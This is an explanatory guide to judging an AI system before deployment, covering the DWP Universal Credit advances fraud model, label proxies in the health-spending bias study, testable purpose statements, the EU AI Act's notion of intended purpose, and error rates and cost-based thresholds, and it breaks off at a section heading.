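# Judging before deployment whether an AI system produces its intended outcome

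## What does it mean for an AI system to produce its intended outcome?

The intended outcome of an AI system is the change an organisation wants from using it. A benefits office, for example, may want to lose less money to fraud, and a hospital may want to catch cancers earlier. The system itself produces a number, a category or some text, and somebody usually has to act on that output before anything changes. Judging a system before deployment means gathering evidence, ahead of full use, on whether its outputs will lead to the intended outcome.

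A model is a mathematical function, fitted to data, that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the model together with the software, data feeds, settings, people and procedures through which it has an effect. A council's chatbot, for example, is a general-purpose language model plus the instructions the council wrote for it, the documents it can search and the staff who take over when it cannot handle a query. Developers mostly test models rather than the systems that organisations deploy.

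### From input to outcome

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment, and repay it later. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25. Some requests are fraudulent. Since May 2022, the department has used a machine-learning model to flag suspicious ones, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

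According to DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model receives claim data when a request for an advance comes in and returns a score, which is the probability that the request is fraudulent. It can estimate this because developers fitted it to training data, in this case past requests, each with a label giving the answer on record. Requests that score above a set threshold go to a member of staff, as *Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, explains. The reviewer checks the evidence and pays or refuses, without seeing the score or knowing that a model picked the case. The department also mixes in control cases to guard against reviewer bias. A false positive is an honest request that the system flags, and a false negative is a fraudulent one that it misses.

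Any link in this chain can fail even when every earlier one works, and the whole chain can fail at the start because of the data. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, ran into a data problem when it matched Child Benefit claims against Home Office travel records to find parents who had left the country. Some residents of Northern Ireland had come home through airports in the Republic, so the records showed them leaving but not returning. HMRC was using data matching, not AI, but a model given the same records would have had the same problem. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* adds that HMRC had dropped an early check against payroll data when it expanded the scheme. Of the 23,794 claims it suspended, HMRC had confirmed 59% as eligible by April 2026, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative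 attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*.

With sound data the score can still be poor, and poor for some people in particular. The department's fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared age groups over the year to March 2025. The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, yet staff were only 0.58 times as likely to refuse the older group's flagged requests. The department concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and said it would retrain it. (DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), on a later effectiveness assessment, followed in July 2026.)

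Even if a model scores requests accurately, the threshold for referring them to staff can be badly set. If it is too low, staff get more referrals than they can read, and if it is too high, most of the fraud goes through. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Staff may also be rushed or lack the evidence to tell an honest request from a false one. Suppose a model flags 90% of fraudulent requests, staff have time to read half of what it flags, and they recognise 80% of the fraud they read. The system stops 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 of the fraud, or 36%. A perfect model would raise that to only 40%, while enough staff to read every referral would raise it to 72% with the same model.

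Even when staff decide correctly, the outcome may hardly change. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from the department's top civil servant, put the model's direct savings at less than £5.0 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, calculated that this was about 2,300 refusals a year, under 0.2% of each year's advances, and could not get the department to say whether the savings exceeded the cost of the tool. Fraud on advances seems to have fallen a good deal since 2020, but the department introduced several controls in that time. It also runs no random checks to measure the true rate, and instead infers a figure from its wider fraud statistics. Its estimate for 2024–25 ranges from £0 to £60 million.

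The same model does well by another measure. DWP reports that staff confirm fraud 2.9 times as often among the requests the model flags as in a random sample. This is compatible with the savings because the ratio measures how well the model picks cases, not what results from picking them. The ratio relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing the organisation cares about. A flag counts as correct if a member of staff refused the payment, whether or not the claimant was a fraudster. The ratio also depends on the comparator, the alternative against which one judges the system, which here is random selection. Before DWP had the model and its other data-driven controls, it made every claimant attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. The ratio doesn't show how the model compares with that approach.

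Public statements about such systems often depend on which link the speaker has in mind. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and how many of those referrals had proved correct. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Read literally, that does not rule out a model that sends requests to staff for a check before payment. A month later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a trial of a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making the decisions.

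### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation, which buyers of AI systems easily confuse. Verification establishes whether a system meets its specification, and validation whether it meets the needs of a particular use. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US standards agency, bases both definitions on the international quality standard ISO 9000. It adds that validation, unlike verification, requires knowing the use case, the setting and what the organisation needs from the system. For the advances model, verification would include checking whether the score comes back in time and whether referrals reach staff without a risk rating, while validation would cover whether the referrals cut losses without holding up honest claimants.

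Verification and validation tend to require knowledge held by different people. NIST observes that a model's developer understands the model but is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will use it, while the end user knows the requirements but lacks the technical insight. A supplier can therefore deliver a thoroughly verified product that nobody has validated. The definitions of both terms are not quite settled either. When NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that covers language models and agents, it was still asking for comments on what they should mean.

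A system can also meet its maker's claims without producing its intended outcome, because the maker chooses what to claim. A fraud model sold as "2.9 times better than random" could meet that claim and still save less money than it costs. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from a US agency that advises on telecommunications and technology policy, distinguishes checking a maker's claims about a system from judging the system by criteria independent of those claims. Checking claims is still attractive because it tends to give a yes or a no, and because consumer law already punishes false claims.

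Most of the numbers people cite about AI come from narrower tests. An evaluator runs the model on test data, which are cases with known answers that were kept out of training, and counts how often it gets them right. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) sorts evaluation methods by how far along the chain they reach. Benchmarks measure what it calls first-order effects, the system's immediate outputs, such as how often it gives the most accurate answer. Whether an AI assistant improves the quality of people's work is a second-order question, and answering it requires observing people as they use the assistant. The link between output and outcome is looser for a chatbot than for a fraud model, because the user may ignore the answer, misread it or use it in a way nobody planned,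 so a benchmark score is a weaker guide to the chatbot's outcome.

### Whether the system works at all

By the early 2020s, researchers had written a great deal about whether AI systems were fair, explainable or open to misuse. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that much of this work took for granted that the systems worked. They called this the functionality assumption. They found it in audits of hiring software, which concentrated on whether the software selected enough people from protected groups and rarely addressed whether anyone had validated it. They also found it in research on trading accuracy against fairness, which presumed that a model without fairness constraints was accurate. Similarly, explanations meant to help a rejected applicant do better next time are useless if the model was wrong about the applicant. Meanwhile, an algorithm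 in Michigan had falsely flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud, and one of the people accused went bankrupt before the state cleared him.

They argue that the order of the questions matters because weighing a product's benefits against its harms makes sense only if the product works. If it does not, existing law on deceptive selling and defective goods may already apply.

To show how AI systems fail, researchers started with a public repository of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology caused the reported harm. They tagged these cases repeatedly until four classes emerged.

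Some tasks are impossible in principle. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a photograph of a face, although nothing in a face indicates whether someone is a criminal. Other tasks are impossible in practice because the data do not exist. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" puts much predictive policing in this category, since no police force has an accurate record of when and where crimes occur.

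Engineering failures come from choices made during development. After a cheating scandal in English tests for British visas, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sat the exam for someone else. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, which lacked the expertise to check the results, began cancelling visas. Experts later estimated the method's error rate at between 1% and 30%. The paper also places missing safeguards in this class. In Idaho, a faulty formula set disabled people's Medicaid allowances, and officials who heard appeals felt it was "beyond my authority and my expertise to question the quality of this result".

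Post-deployment failures appear once real people use a system in real conditions. In one year, the Las Vegas police used unsuitable images in almost half of their facial recognition searches, which made false matches much more likely. Communication failures arise from what sellers tell buyers. The American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition at its default threshold to compare members of Congress with a database of mugshots, and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should set the threshold at 95% or 99%, but it had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%. At least one police client did not know that the default needed changing.

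The collection includes only cases where something had gone wrong, so it can show how systems fail but not how often. The sharp distinction between products that work and products that don't is also hard to maintain. The advances model, for example, picks cases better than chance and saves a little money at an unknown cost, so it is unclear whether it counts as working.

Parts of the paper are now out of date, especially its language-model examples. In one, a search engine asked what to do during a seizure returned advice on what not to do. The paper also called worries about losing control of autonomous systems "extremely premature", because a system has to work before it can work too well. That reason no longer holds, since capable autonomous agents are in ordinary use. Much of the taxonomy still applies because so many of the failures lay outside the model. More capable software does not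 create records of unreported crimes, give an appeals officer the authority to overrule a formula, or make a customer read the manual. An organisation buying a strong general-purpose model in 2026 has less reason to doubt that the model can draft a good letter to a claimant, but as much reason as ever to find out whether sending the letter does any good.

### The criteria

An organisation deciding whether to deploy an AI system has to settle seven questions. A system can fail on any one of them even if it is sound on the other six.

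| Criterion | Question | How an otherwise sound system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What should change, for whom, and how would anyone know? | The system does well at a task that does not serve the organisation's aim |
| Cost of errors | Who bears the harm of each false positive and false negative? | Errors are rare but fall on people who cannot absorb them |
| Training data | What cases and labels did the model learn from? | The labels record past suspicion and not past fraud, and the test data share the fault |
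| Test scores | Is the score evidence that the system can do this job? | The benchmark covers easier or different work |
| Robustness | Does performance hold when inputs or conditions change? | Fraudsters change their methods after launch |
| Full volume | Do software and staff keep up when every case goes through? | Referrals pile up unread |
| Comparison | Is it better than present staff, a simple rule or no action? | A cheaper rule finds the same cases |

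A system's scores on these criteria can't simply be averaged, because the criteria combine like the links in the fraud example, where the shares multiply and a low one reduces the product whatever the others are. If the labels are wrong, a higher test score only means the model reproduces the wrong labels more closely. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) makes the same point about a wider set of qualities, including security and privacy, when it says trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics".

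A system does not have to excel on every criterion to produce its intended outcome. NIST notes that some qualities, such as accuracy and robustness, trade off against each other, and an organisation may reasonably accept less of one to get more of the other. The organisation still has to decide the minimum level it requires on each criterion before deployment, and in some fields the law partly determines that level.

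## How should the purpose be stated so that it can be tested?

An organisation usually starts with a broad aim, such as reducing fraud. This is too vague to test because it doesn't specify whose fraud should fall, by how much, by when, or how much harm to honest people is acceptable. The organisation first has to turn the aim into a claim that evidence could prove wrong. The claim should include the system's intended purpose (a written statement of what the system is for, who will use it, on whom and under what conditions), the intended outcome and a level of success.

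### From an aim to a claim

For the model that flags suspicious requests for Universal Credit advances, the claim has to name the population, setting and users. The population is new claimants who ask for an advance, not everybody on the benefit. The setting is after a request arrives and before any money goes out, and the users are the staff who check flagged requests. The claim should also include what staff do with a flag, because a phone call will probably do less harm than freezing a payment, but may also stop less fraud.

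Choosing the outcome is harder. The number of refusals, which the department already counts, is a poor measure because it rises whenever staff turn more people away, honest or not. Money lost to fraud is closer to what the department wants to measure, but somebody has to investigate a random sample of requests thoroughly, including requests that looked fine. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policymaker's guide from Stanford University's HAI institute, separates criteria, such as accuracy at arithmetic, which people can measure directly, from constructs, such as intelligence, which they can't. Many purposes contain a construct, such as need or merit, so the organisation has to specify what will count as evidence of it.

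The last two things to state are the period and the success level, and the organisation should set both before it sees any results. Otherwise it can later pick whichever figure looks best. For example, the advances model looks much better when judged by how often staff confirm its flags than by how much money it saves.

A bad statement of the purpose would be:

> The model will help the department to reduce fraud in Universal Credit advances by accurately identifying suspicious requests.

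A good statement of the same purpose, with invented figures, would be:

> The model will score every request for an advance from a new Universal Credit claimant before any money is paid. Trained staff will check flagged requests and pay or refuse them on the evidence. Compared with the present checks alone, the model will save the department at least £5 million in fraudulent advances over the first twelve months, after deducting the cost of the model and the extra staff time. The department will estimate its fraud losses with and without the model by thoroughly investigating random samples of requests handled each way. At most 1 in 100 honest claimants will wait more than two extra working days for a payment.

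A model that caught a single fraudster would satisfy the bad statement, whereas the good one can turn out false in several ways, for example if the model saves the money but delays too many honest people.

Nobody can check the good statement in full before launch, because it describes a year that hasn't happened yet, but an evaluator can use it to work out what the earlier tests need to show. Suppose fraud on advances costs £30 million a year under the present checks, the middle of the department's range, and the model and extra staff time cost £2 million. To save a net £5 million, the system has to stop £7 million of fraud, or 23%. If staff have time to read half of what the model flags and recognise 80% of the fraud they read, then a pass mark for a test on past cases is that the model flags 7 ÷ (30 × 0.5 × 0.8) of the fraud, or about 58%.

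By the same calculation, even a perfect model would lead to only 40% of the fraud being stopped at that staffing level. The target therefore can't be met unless fraud costs at least £17.5 million a year, and the department's estimated range for that cost starts at zero.

### How a label can replace the purpose

A model learns from labels, so developers must turn the purpose into one recorded answer for each past case. The label they choose is nearly always a proxy. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) collects examples from systems in use. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime if released, but developers can only record whether the police arrest the defendant again. A child-protection agency in Pennsylvania wants to find maltreated children, but its model predicts whether a child will go into foster care or be reported repeatedly. Developers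 of hiring software may measure job performance by sales figures for sales staff, or by whether flight attendants stay for a year.

Sometimes the proxy is good enough, but this can be hard to tell from test results because evaluators normally score the model against the same proxy label. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues were able to check whether the label was a good proxy in a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care.

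The extra care came from programmes that gave people with complex health needs dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems wanted to reserve them for the patients who needed them most. The model used a year of a patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict the patient's total medical spending the following year. The health system automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

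The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, linked them to medical records and insurance costs, and compared patients who had the same score. The model was fair as a predictor of spending, since Black patients in the top 5% of scores went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But it was not a fair guide to health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%, and blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern.

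The gap arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and inflexible jobs, and to distrust and discrimination in health care. Because less money was spent on Black patients who were equally sick, even a model that predicted costs more accurately would have understated how sick they were.

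To estimate how many people the model missed, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same data by the same method, changing only the label. The results below are for patients held out of training. "Top group" means patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's score.

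| Label | Share of all costs found in top group | Share of active chronic conditions found in top group | Black share of top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the selected patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. But all three models score reasonably well on both of the first two measures, so a buyer shown only those might not think the choice of model mattered much.

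When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Part of that improvement was to be expected, because chronic conditions are a measure of health and the new label included health. The study didn't follow patients to see whether choosing them differently made anyone healthier.

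Spending was an understandable label, since the programmes existed partly to save money and the rest of the industry used it too. But the programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on care such as primary care, so avoidable cost would have been a better label even for an organisation that cared only about its budget. A written purpose that named the outcome would have made this easier to notice. An evaluator can also use the researchers' method without seeing inside a model, by taking cases the model scored equally and comparing them on a second measure of the purpose.

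Doctors did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from each band of scores at the real enrolment rates, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band.

### Labels that record somebody's opinion

Unlike medical spending, which is a fact, many labels record what a staff member once decided. In the advances model, for example, "fraud" means that somebody refused the payment. Amsterdam's welfare-screening model likewise learned from the results of past investigations. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* gives the example of hiring data in which somebody has labelled each person "good candidate" or "not a good candidate". A model trained on those data learns to judge candidates the same way.

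The article draws on an 11-month study of managers at a large health care organisation piloting five AI tools. Developers promised impressive results for all five, but several did extremely poorly. The researchers concluded that managers could judge a tool well by examining its ground truth, meaning the answers its developers had treated as correct. Five tools in one organisation provide limited evidence, but managers can easily ask who wrote the labels and what those people knew at the time.

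Wang and colleagues observe that a model trained on human judgements inherits all their limitations except inconsistency. If a scan contains signs of disease that no specialist can see, specialists will label it healthy, and the model will learn to label such scans healthy too. If the test data carry the same labels, a model that did detect the disease would be marked wrong. Labels based on how the patient's illness later developed would avoid this, but they take time to become available.

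Whether a judgement makes a bad label depends on the system's purpose. An exam board that wants essays marked as its experienced examiners would mark them, only faster, can reasonably train on those examiners' marks. Problems arise when the purpose refers to a fact, such as whether someone committed fraud, but the label records an opinion about it. The organisation can then have a random sample of old cases reinvestigated to find out how often the labels were right.

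### When accurate predictions don't help

Wang and colleagues argue that some systems would fail to serve their purpose even if the label were perfect. They criticise what they call predictive optimization, in which an organisation uses machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. One of their seven objections is that knowing what will happen to someone is different from knowing what to do about it. Most of the seven concern predictions that are inaccurate, unfair or hard to contest, but this one applies however accurate the model is.

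Suppose a college wants fewer students to drop out and offers tutoring to those most at risk. 100 students are going to leave, and a perfect model identifies all of them. If 60 are moving to another city, tutoring won't keep them, so the college can save at most 40 while giving most of its tutoring to the others. The college needs to know which students tutoring would help, but it can't learn this from the model because the labels record who left, not what would have made them stay.

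Decisions can also change the outcome that the model predicts. A court may set higher bail for a defendant with a high risk score, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that higher bail makes reoffending more likely. Focusing on prediction can also steer an organisation away from better remedies. Courts can reduce missed appearances by reminding defendants of their court dates, which doesn't require risk scores.

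The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and three co-authors argued that many policy problems need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, and the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Their main example was hip and knee replacement, where a model could identify patients who would gain little from surgery because they were likely to die within a year. Wang and colleagues reply that the risk of death is a poor predictor of who benefits, since patients recover at different speeds and value the operation differently. The model's predictions were also not especially accurate. By Kleinberg and colleagues' own figures, replacing the riskiest 10% of patients would avert 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, nearly four for each operation averted.

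Some purposes also contain more than one aim. When Covid vaccines were scarce, American authorities could have ranked people by their predicted risk of death, but they used categories such as age bands and health workers. Health workers came early partly because they were at risk and partly because people felt they deserved it. The public could also understand the rules and argue about them. A model optimised for one outcome would not account for people's views about who deserved priority.

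Wang and colleagues conclude that organisations should have to justify such systems before using them, rather than critics having to prove harm each time. They offer 27 questions for this purpose. From 387 reports, articles and web pages, they identified 47 possible examples and chose eight consequential ones to study. They report some evidence for all seven objections in all eight cases, but more than half of those 56 findings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, often because companies had published little. In the abstract of the journal version, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) dropped the phrase "presumptively illegitimate" and wrote that the approach fails "on its own terms".

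The objection about interventions is convincing when people respond very differently to the same action, as with tutoring, but less so when the action has much the same effect on everyone. Refusing a fraudulent payment saves the money whoever the fraudster is, so fraud checks are closer to the umbrella example. An advance request is also already fraudulent or honest when it arrives, so the advances model arguably falls outside the definition.

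A common reply is that people make these decisions badly too. The psychologist Inzlicht makes this case in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, a response to a book by two of the four researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Inzlicht argues that human judgement is inconsistent and biased, that people game interviews as readily as they game software, and that algorithms should be compared with current practice, not perfection. Conversable Economist's *The benefits and dangers of decision making by algorithm* (2025) summarises a related argument by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that algorithms can avoid both bias and noise, meaning inconsistency between similar decisions. Inzlicht also cites the health-spending study as proof that researchers can find and fix an algorithm's bias, which is much harder to do with a person's.

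However, the researchers found the bias only because they had rare access to the scores, the inputs and the patients' records. In a law review article, Solove and Matsumi (2024) accept that algorithms could lead to better outcomes, but object that the comparison overlooks what organisations lose when machines replace people, such as attention to the moral side of a decision. The loss can also be practical. Unlike the dropout model, a tutor who sees that a student is struggling can ask why, and may learn about the move to another city.

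Wang and colleagues concede that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, is worse. The reply is therefore a good argument against banning a whole class of systems, but a weaker defense of any particular one. If caseworkers and a model both pick students whom tutoring can't help, neither serves the college's purpose, and the college should look for a third process before comparing their accuracy.

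### What the law means by intended purpose

In the EU, the provider of an AI system has to describe what the system is for. The provider is whoever puts the system on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The AI Act defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider" (European Commission, *Article 3*). This includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider gives in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Act defines performance as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose.

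The legal definition of purpose requires less than a testable statement does, because it concerns the system's use, not its outcome. For example, a supplier can write that its software ranks job applicants before interview. The software may do that, and perform well in the legal sense, without leading the customer to hire better applicants.

The stated purpose makes clear which uses the supplier's evidence covers. The tests involved particular people, at a particular point in a process, with a particular action to follow, so they may no longer apply if a deployer uses the system for something else. For example, if an official ran the advances model on people who had been claiming for years, its record on advances would be no evidence of how well it picked their cases, and a mistake could interrupt someone's main income instead of delaying a loan.

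Changing a system's purpose can also shift legal responsibility. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover systems that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They note that a deployer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's obligations. The guidelines are not binding, and most of the duties they refer to will not apply until December 2027.

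### Giving a general-purpose model a purpose

All this assumes that somebody knows what the system is for. The company that trains a general-purpose language model usually doesn't, because its customers may use the model to write letters, sort complaints or screen job applicants. Bertuzzi (2025) observed in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that the concept of intended purpose comes from product-safety law and "sits oddly" with such systems. Some suppliers were already trying to reduce their obligations by excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies.

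The European Commission draft would make that harder. If a supplier presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently limit it, the intended purpose will include high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service won't help if the marketing promotes them. This may settle who is responsible, but an evaluator can't test a purpose that covers almost anything. Stanford HAI points out that developers instead test for broad skills such as "reasoning", which they assume will be useful in many jobs. Such a test has construct validity if its score is evidence of the skill, but even a valid score doesn't show that the skill will help with a particular job.

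So the deployer has to supply the purpose. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose a way to do this in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*. A team reads the organisation's policies, process maps and logs, and interviews the people who will choose the system, use it or live with its effects. The interviews can reveal informal workarounds and time pressure, which documents rarely mention. The team then groups what it heard into named constructs, works out how the system might affect each one, and lists things somebody could observe. It records the results in a document called a Context Brief.

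Their example is an invented rail operator with 1,000 employees that is hiring controllers. A purchased tool ranks the applicants, and a chatbot answers recruiters' questions about them. Someone at the operator asks whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework, and this question becomes the construct "productivity". Another concern, that employees will rely on the tool too much and lose skills, becomes "over-reliance". The team suspects that busy recruiters will trust the top of the ranking by default, and that the ranking may overlook skill in handling disruptions. It therefore needs to know how often recruiters overrule the tool, and whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application. The team can't learn either from testing the software alone, so somebody has to watch recruiters use it.

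Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that their paper does not show that the method works in a real deployment, and that many organisations lack the skills or up-to-date documents it needs. The choice of participants also matters. The worked example includes job applicants among the affected groups, but the stakeholder list in the sample brief has only recruiters, a hiring manager and someone from operations.

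The brief also doesn't set final measures, so the operator has to write a testable statement itself. The statement might be that recruiters will spend at least 20% less time on each controller vacancy over the first six months, and that new controllers will score no lower in a standard disruption exercise than those hired the year before. If the operator later wants the same chatbot to answer staff questions about annual leave, it will need another statement and new evidence, even though the model hasn't changed.

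## What does each kind of error cost, and where should the threshold sit?

Moving the threshold usually trades false positives for false negatives, so to choose it well, an organisation needs to know how often each error happens and how much harm each one does.

### Counting the errors

Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications, of which 5% are faulty. A system flags 80% of the faulty applications and 10% of the sound ones. Each application then falls into one of four cells:

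| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 true positives | 950 false positives | 1,350 |
| Passed | 100 false negatives | 8,550 true negatives | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of faulty applications that the system flags, here 400 out of 500, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of sound applications that it flags, here 950 out of 9,500, or 10%. Both rates depend on knowing whether an application is faulty, which staff don't know when they open a flagged one. They want to know how likely it is to be faulty. Precision measures this as the share of flags that are right, here 400 out of 1,350, or about 30%. The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong, about 70%.

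People easily confuse the false positive rate with the false discovery rate, since both sound like "the share of false alarms". A supplier could truthfully report a false positive rate of 10% while the customer's staff found that seven flags in ten were wrong, which is a false discovery rate of 70%.

The gap comes from the base rate, the share of all applications that really are faulty. If half of the 10,000 were faulty, the same system would flag 4,000 of the 5,000 faulty ones and 500 of the 5,000 sound ones, and its precision would be about 89%. In general, for a base rate *b*:

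precision = (*b* × sensitivity) ÷ (*b* × sensitivity + (1 − *b*) × false positive rate)

If one in every 1,000 applications is faulty, precision drops below 1%. A buyer therefore learns little from a supplier's precision figure unless faults were about as common in the test cases as they are in the buyer's applications.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even less helpful when the condition is rare. The system in the table classifies 8,950 applications correctly, or 89.5%. A system that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate but would never find a fault. If half of the applications were faulty, the first system's accuracy would fall to 85%, even though its flags would be three times as likely to be correct.

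The base rate also matters for claims that a model beats random selection, such as the ratio of 2.9 for the Universal Credit advances model. If staff would confirm fraud in 2% of randomly chosen requests, a ratio of 2.9 means a precision of about 6%. If they would confirm it in 20%, the precision is 58%. Flags from the system in the table are 5.9 times as likely to be correct as random picks, but most of them are still wrong.

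### Deriving the threshold

The default threshold is often 50%. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), a paper on medical decisions, describes this as a convention with no clear principle behind it. Medical researchers derived a better rule in 1975, but the paper's review of later work found that people setting thresholds have generally not used it.

The rule follows from comparing two expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that an application is faulty, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. If the office flags the application, it makes a mistake only if the application is sound, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If the office passes it, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

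(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold. Elkan (2001) set out this rule for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and noted that the costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money.

Suppose a wrong flag costs £20 in staff time and delay to the applicant, and a missed fault costs £180. The threshold is then 20 ÷ (20 + 180), or 10%. If a missed fault costs £40, the threshold is 20 ÷ (20 + 40), or 33%.

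To see the rule at work, suppose that of the 10,000 applications, 450 have a score of 50%, 500 have 25%, 400 have 12.5% and the remaining 8,650 have about 1%. The office can draw the line in five places:

| Applications flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Missed faults | Cost if a miss costs £180 | Cost if a miss costs £40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 500 | £90,000 | £20,000 |
| Score of 50% | 225 | 225 | 275 | £54,000 | £15,500 |
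| 25% or more | 350 | 600 | 150 | £39,000 | £18,000 |
| 12.5% or more | 400 | 950 | 100 | £37,000 | £23,000 |
| All | 500 | 9,500 | 0 | £190,000 | £190,000 |

Consistent with the rule, the cheapest choice is to flag everything at 12.5% or above when a miss costs £180, and only the top group when a miss costs £40. If an office kept the 12.5% threshold when a miss costs £40, it would lose £23,000, compared with £20,000 if it had no system at all, even though the model was working as well as before.

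The rule assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 25% of applications with a score of 25% really are faulty. Many models rank cases well without being calibrated. Developers often rebalance their training data, for example by discarding sound applications until half of the remainder are faulty, because some learning methods struggle when one kind of case is rare. A model trained that way will overstate the risk. If only 5% of real applications are faulty, an application that the model scores at 90% has about a 32% chance of being faulty. Elkan gives a formula for this correction, which works as long as faulty and sound applications otherwise look the same as they did in training. An organisation can instead find the best threshold by testing several on past cases, but *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, notes that it would have to repeat the search every time the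 mix of cases changed.

The rule also assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, which is rarely true, because staff have to check the right flags as well as the wrong ones. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), a study of detecting an irregular heartbeat, gives the general version:

threshold = (C_FP − C_TN) ÷ ((C_FP − C_TN) + (C_FN − C_TP))

Here C_TP and C_TN are the costs of a correct flag and a correct pass. If checking a faulty application costs £15 and passing a sound one costs nothing, the 10% threshold rises only to 11%, but the 33% threshold rises to 44%. The simple rule is therefore a decent approximation only when a miss costs much more than the check.

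The costs must also be measured from the same starting point, which Elkan shows is easy to get wrong. One widely used set of German loan data came with a cost table that assigned 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. But a bank that refuses a loan ends up with the same money whichever kind of customer it turned away, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. The mistake doesn't change the threshold, which is a one-in-six chance of default either way, but it does distort the totals. Suppose one bank has one customer in each of the table's four cells, and another lends to four customers who all repay. The first ends up 8 units worse off than the second, but the published table puts the difference at 6. Elkan recommends measuring gains and losses from the moment before the decision.

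The costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, the bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of it if it approves a legitimate one. If it refuses a payment, it gains $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses $20 if it wasn't. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds 23%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds 4%. This means it can be in the bank's interest to refuse a payment that is almost certainly legitimate.

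### Working out what an error does

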